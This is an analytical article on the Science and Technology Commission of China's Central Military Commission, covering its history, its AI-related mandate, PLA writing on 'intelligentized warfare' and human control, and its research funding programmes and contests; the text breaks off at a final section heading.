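# The Science and Technology Commission of China's Central Military Commission and military AI

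## Official documents: how the commission was founded and what it is charged to do

The Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (中央军委科学技术委员会, usually shortened to 军委科技委) is the part of China's military headquarters that oversees defence science strategy and research on new technologies, including artificial intelligence. It took its present form in January 2016, under Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, during a major reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces. The commission publishes very little, so outsiders know it from a few official texts, officers' speeches, calls for research proposals, purchasing records and personnel notices. Any account of its part in Chinese military AI therefore depends on what can reliably be inferred from these sources.

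### The PLA, the CMC and the commission

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's entire military, including its navy and air force, and has about two million people on active service. It belongs to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the state. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) finds that the demand for loyalty to the Party dominates Chinese defence policy and permeates the PLA's organisational culture.

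The Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping has chaired since 2012. Formally there are two CMCs, one of the Party and one of the state. According to Exovera's *PLA as Organization v3.0* (2024), a report on a conference of PLA specialists, there is no real difference between them, and the Party's is the one to pay attention to. Xi cut the CMC from eleven members to seven in 2017, and by January 2026 purges had removed five of the six uniformed members it had after the 2022 Party congress.

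The Science and Technology Commission is one of fifteen staff organs that work under the CMC's few members. The two bodies are easy to confuse in English because both are called "commissions". The CMC makes the decisions, while the Science and Technology Commission advises it and manages one field on its behalf. The commission's director does not sit on the CMC. In 2024, the only staff organ chiefs who did were those for joint operations, political work and Party discipline.

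### From COSTIND to the General Armament Department

A body with roughly the commission's job has existed since the 1980s. In the summer of 1982 China merged three bodies that had divided defence research and production among themselves: the PLA's National Defense Science and Technology Commission, the defence industry office of the State Council (China's cabinet), and the office of a CMC body for science, technology and armaments. The new Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND) answered to both the CMC and the State Council, employed soldiers and civilians, and oversaw research, production and procurement. Its Science and Technology Committee gave technical direction, and the committee's first deputy directors included the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen and the nuclear physicist Zhu Guangya.

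COSTIND thus combined the makers of weapons and their buyer in one organization. In 1998 the government split it up. The military side became part of a new General Armament Department, which ran weapons development for the PLA, while a civilian body that kept the name COSTIND reported to the State Council. The Science and Technology Committee moved to the new department, and Zhu became the committee's director. Ten years later the government renamed the civilian COSTIND the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) and placed it under the new Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. SASTIND still regulates the defence industry.

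The commission descends from the committee that stayed with the military. The two share a Chinese title, 科学技术委员会. *Weiyuanhui* can mean either "committee" or "commission", and the usual English translations use a different word for each body, which makes the 2016 one sound newer than it does in Chinese.

### What the 2016 reform changed

Until 2016, four general departments (staff, politics, logistics and armament) ran the PLA and also served as the army's headquarters. Their chiefs sat on the CMC, represented their departments there and carried out its decisions within them. The CMC itself had a small staff of about 1,000 people in its General Office.

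Party leaders announced in late 2013 that they would overhaul the military's four-department structure. According to the US National Defense University's *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA*, their aims included a new command system and closer cooperation between soldiers and civilians in developing technology. Xi took charge of a leading group on the reform early in 2014. On 11 January 2016 the defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, presented the result at a press conference, available in English as Xinhua's *The Ministry of National Defense press conference on Central Military Commission restructuring* (2016). Fifteen organs directly under the CMC replaced the four departments: seven departments, three commissions and five smaller offices.

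*Central Military Commission Reforms* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019), an appendix to the National Defense University volume, gives three reasons for the reorganization. The PLA wanted to plan and fight joint operations, which was hard while the army's own headquarters ran everything. Xi wanted tighter Party control over departments that had enjoyed considerable autonomy under his predecessors. The PLA also wanted better access to civilian science. The Science and Technology Commission serves the third aim. It was previously a committee under the chief of the General Armament Department, but is now a separate organ that answers to the leaders of the CMC.

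The reform abolished the General Armament Department. A new army headquarters took over equipment work for the ground forces. Most of the remaining work of developing, testing and buying weapons passed to a new Equipment Development Department, whose first head, General Zhang Youxia, had led the General Armament Department. The Science and Technology Committee moved up to the CMC with its director, Liu, who had held the post since 2014.

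It is less clear how much this changed the commission's work. Saunders and colleagues write that it "continues" to advise the leadership on weapons development and to link the armed forces with the defence industry. The same director was therefore left doing much the same job, but reporting more directly to the top. They also doubt that more direct reporting will always help, because the new arrangement sends more decisions up to Xi, who has little time. One PLA source told them that many of the senior officers Xi had promoted preferred to pass decisions upwards.

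### Mandate, rank and bureaus

Wu said the commission would strengthen strategic management of defence science, promote "independent innovation" and coordinate the integration of civilian and military technology. Three years later, China's State Council (2019) gave a fuller official statement in the defence white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era*, which listed the duties of all fifteen organs. The commission is to handle "the strategic management of national defense S&T [science and technology]", organise and guide "cutting-edge technological innovation", and promote "the CMI [civil-military integration] of S&T".

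This list does not mention AI. Elsewhere, the white paper names AI, along with quantum information, big data and cloud computing, as a cutting-edge technology that armed forces are adopting at a growing pace. If the commission guides cutting-edge innovation, then AI falls within its remit. That is a sound reading, but it makes AI one of several fields the commission covers and does not imply that the commission alone is responsible for it.

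The last of the three duties, "civil-military integration", is the white paper's English for 军民融合, which most analysts translate as military-civil fusion. This is the Chinese policy of making civilian firms, universities and technology serve defence needs, and the reverse. Official translators have tended to soften the phrase. In China Daily's bilingual text of the white paper, *新时代的中国国防(双语全文)* (2019), the same term is translated in another passage as "aligning civil and military endeavors".

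*China's Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA* (Yatsuzuka, 2021), a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, explains that the PLA wanted such a policy because the technologies it sought were being developed outside the closed circle of state-owned arms makers and military institutes that had traditionally supplied it. By Yatsuzuka's figures, the private sector funded a little under 80% of Chinese research and development. Earlier leaders had also talked about civil-military cooperation. Xi's government made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015 and tried to bring in new suppliers, for instance by simplifying the licences that private companies need before they can work on weapons. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes "national strategic integration" as the new guiding approach, which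 is broader than military-civil fusion and aims to join the most strategic parts of the economy to the military and security systems. The published mandate of 2019 still uses the older term.

The commission's rank is middling. The PLA grades organisations as well as officers on a fifteen-step scale, and Exovera's *PLA as an Organization v3.0 Update* (2024) places the commission at "theater command deputy leader", the grade of a deputy chief of one of the PLA's five regional commands. The Equipment Development Department and five other CMC organs are one step higher. A junior organ can't easily give orders to a senior one, so the commission probably has to persuade the people who buy weapons. But grade is only a rough guide to influence. The CMC's General Office has the same grade as the commission, yet it comes first in the official order of precedence, where the commission is tenth, and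 it handles nearly every document that goes to or from the CMC's leaders. The grades are also partly outsiders' reconstructions. Exovera changed four of the fifteen grades between June and October 2024, though not the commission's.

Outsiders know of three bureaus within the commission: a general bureau (综合局), a Science and Technology Innovation Bureau (科技创新局) and a Science and Technology Strategy Bureau (科技战略局). The names of the last two closely match its mandate. The commission also hires civilians, and Yatsuzuka cites a public recruitment notice from 2021.

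### Who does what

Several other bodies have a hand in Chinese defence technology, and their formal jobs differ as follows.

| Body | Answers to | Formal job |
|---|---|---|
| The commission | CMC | Strategy for defence science, frontier research, military-civil fusion in technology |
| Equipment Development Department | CMC | Planning, developing, testing and buying weapons |
| SASTIND | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Regulating the defence industry |
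| Academy of Military Sciences | CMC | Leading the PLA's own research |
| National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) | CMC | Technical education and research |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Party Central Committee | National science policy |

The white paper makes the Equipment Development Department responsible for research and development as well as procurement, so its mandate overlaps with the commission's where new ideas are developed into weapons. In the usual simplified account, the commission looks ahead and funds early research through its own programmes, while the department buys what the forces need now. Yatsuzuka infers from the commission's origins in the General Armament Department that it "appears" to promote weapons development, with a focus on the military use of new technology, in cooperation with the Equipment Development Department. No official text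 specifies which of the two decides that a technology is ready to pass from one to the other.

In 2017 the PLA set up another CMC body, the Steering Committee on Military Scientific Research. Press reports at the time said that this committee, rather than the commission, was modeled on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Yatsuzuka suggests that the commission handles applied research connected with equipment, while the steering committee handles basic and theoretical research. This is a guess, since Yatsuzuka notes that the committee's detailed structure is not public. It is also slightly at odds with the commission's mandate, which makes it responsible for "cutting-edge" innovation.

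Under the white paper's scheme, the research is done outside the commission. The Academy of Military Sciences leads, the institutes of the individual services do most of the work, and military universities and units supplement them. The Academy was mainly a centre for military theory until 2017, when Xi reorganised it and told it to bring theory and technology closely together. Its most important part for AI is the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, which has an Artificial Intelligence Research Center in Beijing and a sister centre for unmanned systems. Yatsuzuka reports that the institute recruited 50 civilian researchers in 2020 and then another 100, and takes such hiring partly as a sign that the PLA struggles to train enough experts of its own. Because the AI centre belongs to the Academy, its results count as the commission's work only if the commission set the task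 or paid for it.

NUDT is the PLA's leading technical university and has long been strong in computing. It built Tianhe-2, the supercomputer that the white paper cites as an example of Chinese military innovation. The evidence on its AI work is thinner. *The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation*, a Brookings paper by Gerald Epstein and Amy Nelson, concludes that the Strategic Support Force, the PLA's arm for space, cyber and electronic warfare until the PLA abolished it in 2024, was not the centre of the PLA's AI effort. The paper judges that AI to help commanders make decisions "likely" comes from NUDT and the Academy of Military Sciences, but it names no particular system. It does not mention the commission, which fits the commission's role as a headquarters body that steers research and builds nothing itself.

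The Central Science and Technology Commission, the last body in the table, is easy to confuse with the commission because their names are so similar. The Party created it in March 2023 to plan and coordinate science policy across ministries, research institutes and industry. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang leads it, and the Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its office. Cheung sees it as a return to the Cold War pattern, when the Party's top leaders ran strategic science directly through bodies such as the Central Special Commission of 1962, which oversaw the nuclear, missile and satellite programmes. It covers the whole country's science rather than just defence, and it ranks far above the commission, a staff organ of the CMC, because it belongs to the Party's Central Committee. How the two coordinate on technologies relevant to both, including AI, is not public.

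### Budget, staff and influence

Official texts are good evidence of the commission's formal duties, but of little else. The 2016 press conference and the 2019 white paper agree on those duties, and the white paper is more specific. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* (August 2019) describes the white paper as a tool for signalling and propaganda that offered little transparency beyond limited updates.

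The most obvious gap is the commission's budget. The white paper breaks down defence spending by year into only three categories: personnel, training and upkeep, and equipment. It has no separate line for research, let alone AI, so the commission's budget could fall anywhere within these figures. Equipment spending rose from 177.4 billion yuan in 2010 to 428.8 billion in 2017, when total defence spending was 1,043.2 billion. The white paper also gives no headcount for the commission or any other CMC organ.

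The commission's influence is even harder to judge from a list of its duties. Wirth describes a system that concentrates decisions in Xi as CMC chairman. In such a system, the influence of an organ without a seat on the CMC depends on how much the CMC's leaders listen to it, which official texts do not record. Both of the commission's directors so far later fell from power, and its published duties gave no reason to expect this.

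Military-civil fusion has, however, created another source of information. The PLA wants private companies and civilian researchers to work for it, so it has to tell them what it needs. As Yatsuzuka points out, it now posts procurement notices and job advertisements online for that reason, and these contain the kind of detail that the white paper lacks.

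## Speeches and military writing: the commission and "intelligentized warfare"

The white paper's list of the commission's duties does not mention AI, but the commission's first director, Liu Guozhi, spoke publicly about AI at least twice in 2017. He discussed what the PLA calls "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), a future form of war in which AI shapes weapons, command and decisions. Chinese officers, military academics and arms engineers have published a great deal about it, and several foreign researchers have surveyed this work.

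### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages: mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Informatized warfare is organised around information networks, and the third stage adds AI. In *Intrinsic Logic of Integrated Development of Mechanization, Informatization, and Intelligentization* (2024), Wang Huaimin, a computer scientist at NUDT, writes that the mechanized age produced the computer, which took armed forces past the limits of mechanization. Wang expects AI, a product of the informatized age, to do the same for the limits of informatization. One such limit is that networked sensors now send commanders more data than their staffs can process.

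According to an article in the PLA Daily of 18 March 2021, a precision strike has four steps: finding and identifying the target, tracking it, firing, and assessing the damage. Command is involved in all of them. In informatized warfare, a strike on a mobile missile launcher might begin with a drone filming a suspicious vehicle and sending the video over a network to headquarters. Analysts compare the video with radar and other reports and identify the vehicle as a launcher. Staff officers work out which units could hit it and draft a few options. The commander picks one and sends the order, and a second drone films the result. The network moves the information quickly, but people interpret it at every step, and the launcher may have driven away before they finish.

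In intelligentized warfare, many small unmanned sensors watch the area, and their software recognises the launcher. Algorithms match the sighting with other intelligence, including material from the internet, and predict where the launcher will go next. A decision aid compares the available weapons and proposes a strike. The commander approves it, or has approved this type of target in advance and only supervises. Software assesses the damage and proposes a second strike if the first has failed. Military writers say a commander who approves each action is "in the loop", and one who supervises and can step in is "on the loop". If the system acts without approval or supervision, humans are "out of the loop". The PLA Daily article describes combining the machine's analysis with human judgment to choose what to hit.

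The PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, so no official definition settles how much of this qualifies. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, calls the definitions "purposefully vague". Some Chinese scholars doubt that intelligentized warfare is a new stage. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a journal article on AI and the form of war, conclude that AI is moving armed forces towards informatized warfare with intelligent units.

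### Liu Guozhi on AI

Liu is a physicist who worked on high-power microwaves, and he belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences until it took him off its list of members. He made the first of his two statements in March 2017, during the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where he was a deputy. China Military Online, a PLA news site, published his remarks on 7 March. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, translates the main points. Liu said that the world was "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution" and that AI would speed up military change and fundamentally alter military units, their equipment, and how they operate and generate combat power. He urged the PLA to use disruptive technology for 弯道超车, literally overtaking on a bend, and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

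The second statement came on 22 October 2017, during the 19th Party Congress in Beijing. In a report by CCTV News, the state broadcaster's news service, Liu called military intelligentization a "rare opportunity" and again used the phrase about overtaking on a bend. In the metaphor, a stronger military keeps its lead on a straight road, where everyone is improving the same weapons, but can lose it on a bend, when the technology changes direction.

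Liu formally spoke for himself in both statements. Neither was a commission document, and the March headline identified him as a congress deputy, while the October one gave only his name and rank. Still, a serving general in charge of a CMC organ was unlikely to contradict his superiors in state media. His remarks are good evidence of a view the military leadership was content to see published, but much weaker evidence of what the commission was working on.

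Liu's remarks also don't show that the commission originated the idea. In October he was repeating policy, because Xi had told the Congress four days earlier that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". His March remarks came before Xi's speech, but others in the PLA had published similar views before him. Kania cites a January 2016 PLA Daily article on an "intelligentization military revolution" by Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University, who had been writing on the subject since the early 2000s. In August 2016 the CMC's Joint Staff Department publicly called for the use of AI in command.

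Liu also wanted military-civil fusion to avoid duplicated work and use unified standards. Between 2020 and 2022, several of the experts Bresnick read were still complaining about missing standards for data, algorithms and unmanned vessels, among other things.

### Could machines outrun commanders?

Kania drew on Chinese press reports, government plans, academic and technical articles, and patents, and presented the report as an initial survey. She argued that the PLA was changing its approach to the United States. Since the 1990s it had built "trump card" weapons aimed at American weak points. It now saw itself as close to catching up in AI, and would try to get ahead by inventing new ways of fighting.

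The PLA's thinking about intelligentized warfare was strongly influenced by AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in spring 2016. The PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and many of its strategists concluded that a machine could manage the complex planning that war requires. Kania therefore expected the PLA to put particular weight on AI for command decisions, war games and training. There was some evidence of this in practice. By December 2015 a team under Liu Zhong at NUDT had given some units a new command system, at least as an experiment. Admirers called it an "external brain" for commanders, but Kania could not establish how much AI it contained. In September 2017 a war-gaming program, CASIA-Prophet 1.0, beat human teams by 7 to 1 in a competition at the National Defense University.

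Unlike the white paper, Kania's report notes that the commission is one of the agencies officially responsible for carrying out the New Generation AI Development Plan, along with the Equipment Development Department and the office of the Party's commission for military-civil fusion. The State Council issued the plan in July 2017, and its uses for AI include command decisions and defence equipment. In August 2017 the Science and Technology Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a joint plan for military-civil fusion in science. Kania expected the commission to help lead the PLA's research agenda, perhaps in a role like DARPA's. But the military funding that Kania traces runs mainly through the Equipment Development Department and the services' equipment departments, and Kania's report credits no AI system to the commission.

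The "singularity" of the title comes from Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, who wrote about it on China Military Online in March 2016. It is the point at which the human mind can no longer follow the fighting. The reasoning is that AI shortens the OODA loop, the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. If one side runs the loop at machine speed, the other has to keep up or lose the initiative, and human approval becomes the slowest step. Commanders then have to stop approving individual actions and keep only overall authority.

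Kania thought the PLA might be more ready than the US military to take humans out of the loop. Her report is more cautious than its title, though. She wrote that consensus within the PLA was unlikely, and that a rapid move to full autonomy was improbable in an army whose leaders like to keep control at the top. Liu did not predict full autonomy either, and said in his March remarks that he expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

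Later surveys suggest that Chen's view was a minority one. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) studied 52 articles for CNA, an American research organisation. The articles appeared in six Party, government and military outlets between October 2017 and December 2020, and PLA-affiliated organisations published three-quarters of them. Most of the writers expected humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, with looser control over machines in tactical fighting. Many relied on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars, and argued that humans still have to design and manage the weapons, that war is about influencing a human enemy, and that machines lack ingenuity. A minority held that speed and complexity would eventually push humans out altogether. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding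 of what intelligentized warfare is.

Bresnick's survey, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives another reason to doubt the singularity argument. It covers 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Most of the experts in this smaller group thought the United States was ahead. They worried about sensors, communications, cyber security and testing, and above all about data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI systems, and exercises are a poor substitute. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data still exists only on paper. Chen's argument depends on machines being reliable as well as fast. If the software is wrong about the battlefield, a commander who waits for a human check may lose less than one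 who doesn't. However, Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are among Chinese experts.

By 2026 the discussion had become more practical. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the PLA wants AI mainly to improve its "kill chains", the sequences of steps that run from finding a target to destroying it. This means building AI into every part of the chain, combining information from land, sea, air and other domains, getting many machines to work together, and moving data between them. Logistics also comes up often in official military media. Wang and colleagues find that many decision-makers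 are starting to see that connecting all of this is difficult and may give an enemy new points to attack.

### Human control and Party control

Much of the distrust in Bresnick's sample concerns systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Several authors call machine learning a black box and worry that commanders will not trust recommendations nobody can explain to them. Others point out that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a neural network, or that enemies could corrupt its training data. They fear attacks on civilians and friendly forces, and a loss of control that could widen a war. At least one expert explicitly urges caution in using military AI. These concerns are close to the US Defense Department's, which makes it hard to argue that Chinese military experts simply care less about safety.

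The official position is that AI assists commanders and cannot replace them. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used a keyword search of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 to measure how often the newspaper repeats this position. The number of articles that explicitly left final authority over AI-enabled operations with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number covering AI grew somewhat more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. The usual justification for keeping a human in command is that only a human can bear responsibility for war.

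China takes the same position abroad. In its submission to the United Nations on military AI, under a 2024 General Assembly resolution, it calls for humans to control the relevant weapons and bear final responsibility. On 11 March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. He was answering a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Such statements are partly criticism of the United States, and they commit the PLA to very little in practice.

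The PLA also has a political reason to keep humans in charge. Its founding rule is that "the Party commands the gun", and a machine that decides for itself takes a decision away from the Party's chain of command. Kania thought that the desire for control could also favour automation. Senior officers who distrust their subordinates might prefer a machine that follows orders, though they may be no more willing to delegate to software. The Party had already had trouble with AI in 2017, when the technology company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party.

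Faster war also puts more pressure on human commanders, so keeping humans in command does not remove the problem. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) finds that PLA writers recognise this. Some PLA researchers favour "mission command", in which a superior sets the aim and junior officers choose how to reach it. RAND's summary of the work contrasts this approach with Beijing's preference for centralised political control.

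Lim argues that Xi's purges have undermined the official line, set out in the PLA Daily, that experienced commanders are irreplaceable. The removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026 left no one at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim attributes both the purges and the turn to AI to Xi's doubts about his officers' competence, and argues that Xi hopes machines will make up for their shortcomings.

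The first half of this is easy to accept, but the second is harder to prove. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, years before he removed these two men, so their removal cannot explain why the policy began. Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for articles that recommended AI as a remedy for weak officers and found none. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because their sample ends in 2020 and publishing such an article would be risky for an officer. Lim also cautions that everything in the PLA Daily has institutional approval, so the counts measure what the PLA has publicly committed itself to, not what its officers believe.

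### AI and nuclear deterrence

Strategic stability exists between two nuclear powers when neither has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Most of the experts Bresnick cites think AI and other new technologies could damage it, though Bresnick's search terms included "strategic stability" and "deterrence", which would tend to turn up authors already concerned with the question. Faster systems leave leaders less time to correct a mistake, and a false alarm or a biased algorithm could lead them to misjudge the other side. Some authors fear cyber or autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. Some of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey add that AI makes a surprise first strike more effective, and that cheap robots make war less costly to start. Despite these concerns, the experts Bresnick cites generally favour developing the weapons, because they see them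 as the PLA's best chance of winning.

Jia and Wang reach the opposite conclusion about stability. They describe current AI as a tool that processes data under clear rules. In their view, it makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets forces work as decentralised networks that are harder to destroy, and speeds up the decision cycle. They argue that these changes strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence but leave the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence intact, and that AI may even help preserve a fragile balance between those powers.

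Jia and Wang's case is strongest if AI stays in conventional forces. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of American military AI, argue that it will not. They accuse the United States of letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons, where it could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike and make a crisis more likely to escalate. Jia and Wang's view of AI as a rule-bound tool has also become less convincing since 2020. Ding and Jiang still recommend that China build up its own intelligentized forces while promoting international rules. Jia, Wang, Ding and Jiang are all civilian academics, so their disagreement shows the range of Chinese opinion but cannot establish what the PLA's nuclear planners think.

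### Xi's call in July 2026

These doubts have not slowed the official policy. After Xi's 2017 speech, the five-year plan adopted in 2021 required the PLA to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. Xi repeated that formula in his report to the Party Congress in October 2022. The Hudson Institute counted three uses of the word "intelligent" in the report.

OECD's *China Accelerates AI Integration in Military Modernization* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, says that in July 2026 Xi directed the PLA to bring AI, autonomous systems and unmanned technology further into its operations. It gives the aim as an "intelligent military system" by 2027. Xi may have been restating an old deadline, since the PLA already had modernisation goals for its centenary in August 2027. The summary does not mention the commission.

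### Who writes about military AI

Surveys like these depend on what Chinese authors are able and willing to publish. Those who know about secret programmes cannot describe them, and the rest may not know much. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treats an author's recommendation that China develop a technology as a sign that the technology is lacking. This approach is sensible, but it shows what Chinese authors want and worry about, which may differ from what the PLA has built.

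Few of the authors have a visible connection with the commission. Of Bresnick's 59 articles, 20 came from people in the PLA or its academies, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities. The remaining 11 had other affiliations or none listed. NUDT was the most common affiliation, and the commission was not among the top seven. Of the officers quoted above, only Liu has a known post at the commission, and both of his statements date from 2017.

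## Calls for proposals: what the commission funds, and the comparison with DARPA

The commission's calls for research proposals are better evidence of its priorities than Liu's speeches because they offer funding. Information about them is scattered, though. University research offices post notices about military funds open to their staff, and scientists list defence grants on their CVs or thank the programmes in journal articles. Contest organisers publish rules, and journalists report what state television reveals about new military bodies.

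Outsiders know of three main programmes from these scraps of information. The Foundation Strengthening Plan, usually called the 173 Program, pays for basic research. The Rapid Response Small Group looks for commercial technology that the PLA could use within about a year. The National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone (国防科技创新特区) is a scheme for funding new defence technology, not an industrial park.

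### The 173 Program

Nanchang Hangkong University's *各类科技项目信息指南* (2022), a list of funding sources for university staff, includes the 173 Program. One part of the program, the "technology field fund", supports research into new principles, concepts, methods and technologies, mainly led by scientists under 45. Larger grants are worth 2 to 3 million yuan (roughly $300,000 to $450,000 at the time) and ordinary ones up to 1 million yuan. Projects can last up to three years. "Military intelligence" (军事智能), which here means AI for military use, not spying, comes first among fifteen main fields. The others include materials, energy, target detection, computing and electronics.

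The call described in the guide covered 403 research directions, of which 19 were in the open category and 384 were in categories labelled A and B. The guide doesn't define these labels for the 173 Program, but in its entry for a civil space programme, category A is secret and staff have to read it at the research office. If the labels mean something similar here, outsiders can see only about 5% of the topics. The field names show that the commission funds AI research, but not which problems it wants solved.

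Open topics can be very specific. The PLA's equipment pre-research programme, which appears to belong to its weapons buyers rather than the commission, published a 47-page list in 2022, *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*. The first topic is an augmented-reality helmet system that lets a soldier on an urban special operation give commands by moving their eyes. The software must learn to calibrate itself without the soldier having to stare at dots. It must get at least 90% of commands right, with no more than 5% triggered by accident. One team would get up to 2 million yuan and 24 months to build a prototype.

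The path from a call to an award is easiest to follow at SASTIND, the civilian regulator, because Beijing Institute of Technology's 2022 guide sets out the steps:

1. SASTIND collects suggestions for topics from universities, assesses them and publishes a call.
2. A researcher writes a proposal. The university's finance office checks the budget, and its research office checks the form and submits it.
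3. SASTIND has an outside body review the proposals, picks the winners and issues approvals.
4. Each winner writes a detailed statement of the work, which goes through a second review.
5. At the end come an audit and tests against the agreed targets.

The commission's own procedure may differ, but if it also asks universities what to put in its calls, the topics reflect what researchers want to work on as well as what the PLA needs.

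### The Rapid Response Small Group

The commission set up the first Rapid Response Small Group in Shenzhen, China's main technology hub, in 2018, and teams in Chongqing and Dalian followed. *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (De La Bruyère, 2021) collects 57 of the group's requests for technology and six of its contests. According to the Shenzhen Party office for military-civil fusion, the group's staff visit companies every month to look for products with military uses. They also publish military needs, usually asking for a solution within 6 to 12 months, and hold demonstrations where officers can meet companies and investors.

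The group's first seven requests, on 11 April 2018, included software to recognise targets at sea from video. Most of the others were for parts, such as a heat sink, a servo controller and a flexible high-voltage cable. Later requests were for low-cost air-to-surface missile technology, drones that can avoid obstacles, and ways to take over the radio link of a small drone above a city and to identify people in the dark. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the group asked for a drone for use in infected areas within five days. In some requests, it told applicants to give priority to Chinese materials, equipment and systems.

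De La Bruyère sorted the 63 requests and contests by technology, with 17 in autonomy and guidance, 17 in sensing and networks, and 14 in manufacturing. She found that advanced algorithms and software "do not feature prominently", which she suggests could be due to secrecy, the longer time such work needs, or a lower priority. Secrecy is quite plausible given how little of the 173 fund is open. Some of the AI is also counted under other categories. A request for a drone that tracks targets, for example, counts as autonomy even though most of the difficulty lies in the software.

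The contests were more clearly about AI. In April 2019 teams competed to write algorithms for processing large volumes of satellite images. In December 2019 they compared methods for detecting ground targets in cities, using the same set of real video. The "Ground Sentinel" challenge of January 2020 called for software that could recognise faces, suspicious objects and dangerous behaviour in surveillance footage. The commission's programmes are hard to tell apart from outside. The special zone's expert group helped run four of the six contests, all in December 2019 and January 2020, and the Nanchang guide describes the Rapid Response Small Group under the 173 Program's heading.

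In June 2019 Elsa Kania described the commission's plans, funds and contests to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Her testimony covers the programmes at an early stage. By De La Bruyère's count, the Rapid Response Small Group had by then published ten requests and held two contests, and it published another 47 requests by the end of April 2020. De La Bruyère's list stops there, so it doesn't show whether the pace lasted.

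### Military-civil fusion in practice

These programmes are concrete examples of military-civil fusion. The 173 Program brings young academics into defence research, and the Rapid Response Small Group brings in companies that have never made weapons. The contests involve a wider mix of organisations. The partners for a challenge on docking drones in mid-air included two state arms groups, three universities, a think tank and an aviation sports school in Datong. In another contest, in Chongqing, teams set up wireless networks in buildings, across city blocks and in underground passages, and judges scored them on voice and video quality and average delay. Its organisers included the PLA's Army Research Institute, institutes of the arms maker NORINCO and the city's science bureau.

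De La Bruyère argues from such contests that fusion joins military and civilian outputs as well as inputs, so the PLA's innovation money also pays for tools to control civilian life, such as smart-city surveillance. Her best example is Ground Sentinel, whose organisers gave priority to applicants that had already supplied national ministries and provincial security systems. The contest rules also fit a more ordinary explanation, which is that armies need to guard bases and fight in cities, and firms with police contracts have the most experience with this kind of video.

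The commission also makes policy for military-civil fusion. The plan it issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology in August 2017, *“十三五”科技军民融合发展专项规划*, describes earlier work to open research equipment to both military and civilian users and to move dual-use technology between the two sectors. It notes that joint institutes and industrial parks already existed in Beijing's Zhongguancun district and the city of Mianyang. Kania (2023) later testified to the same US body, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, that fusion was aimed especially at new fields in which the American lead was "neither assured nor unassailable", among them robotics, AI and quantum technology.

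### Quantum technology, brain science and swarms

The commission is also interested in new fields other than AI, but the public evidence for them is thin. The 2017 plan lists China's quantum communication satellite among the major achievements of military-civil fusion, but the commission can take little credit for it, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project and launched the satellite in August 2016, seven months after the commission took its present form. None of the 57 rapid-response requests is for quantum technology.

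There is more evidence of interest in swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another. In November 2019 the Rapid Response Small Group asked for a system to launch vertical-takeoff aircraft quickly and in dense groups. In March 2020 it gave applicants 12 months to develop navigation for formations of humans and machines moving together underwater. Both technologies would be useful for swarms, although neither request uses the word.

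Funding for brain science is the hardest to document. The field does not appear in the 57 requests or among the fifteen main fields the Nanchang guide lists for the 173 Program. Liu, the commission's first director, predicted that the highest form of intelligence would combine human and machine, which suggests he was interested in brain science but does not show that the commission funded it. Quantum technology and brain science are both long-term basic research, so any money for them is more likely to be in the restricted parts of the 173 Program than in requests for delivery within a year.

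### Is the commission China's DARPA?

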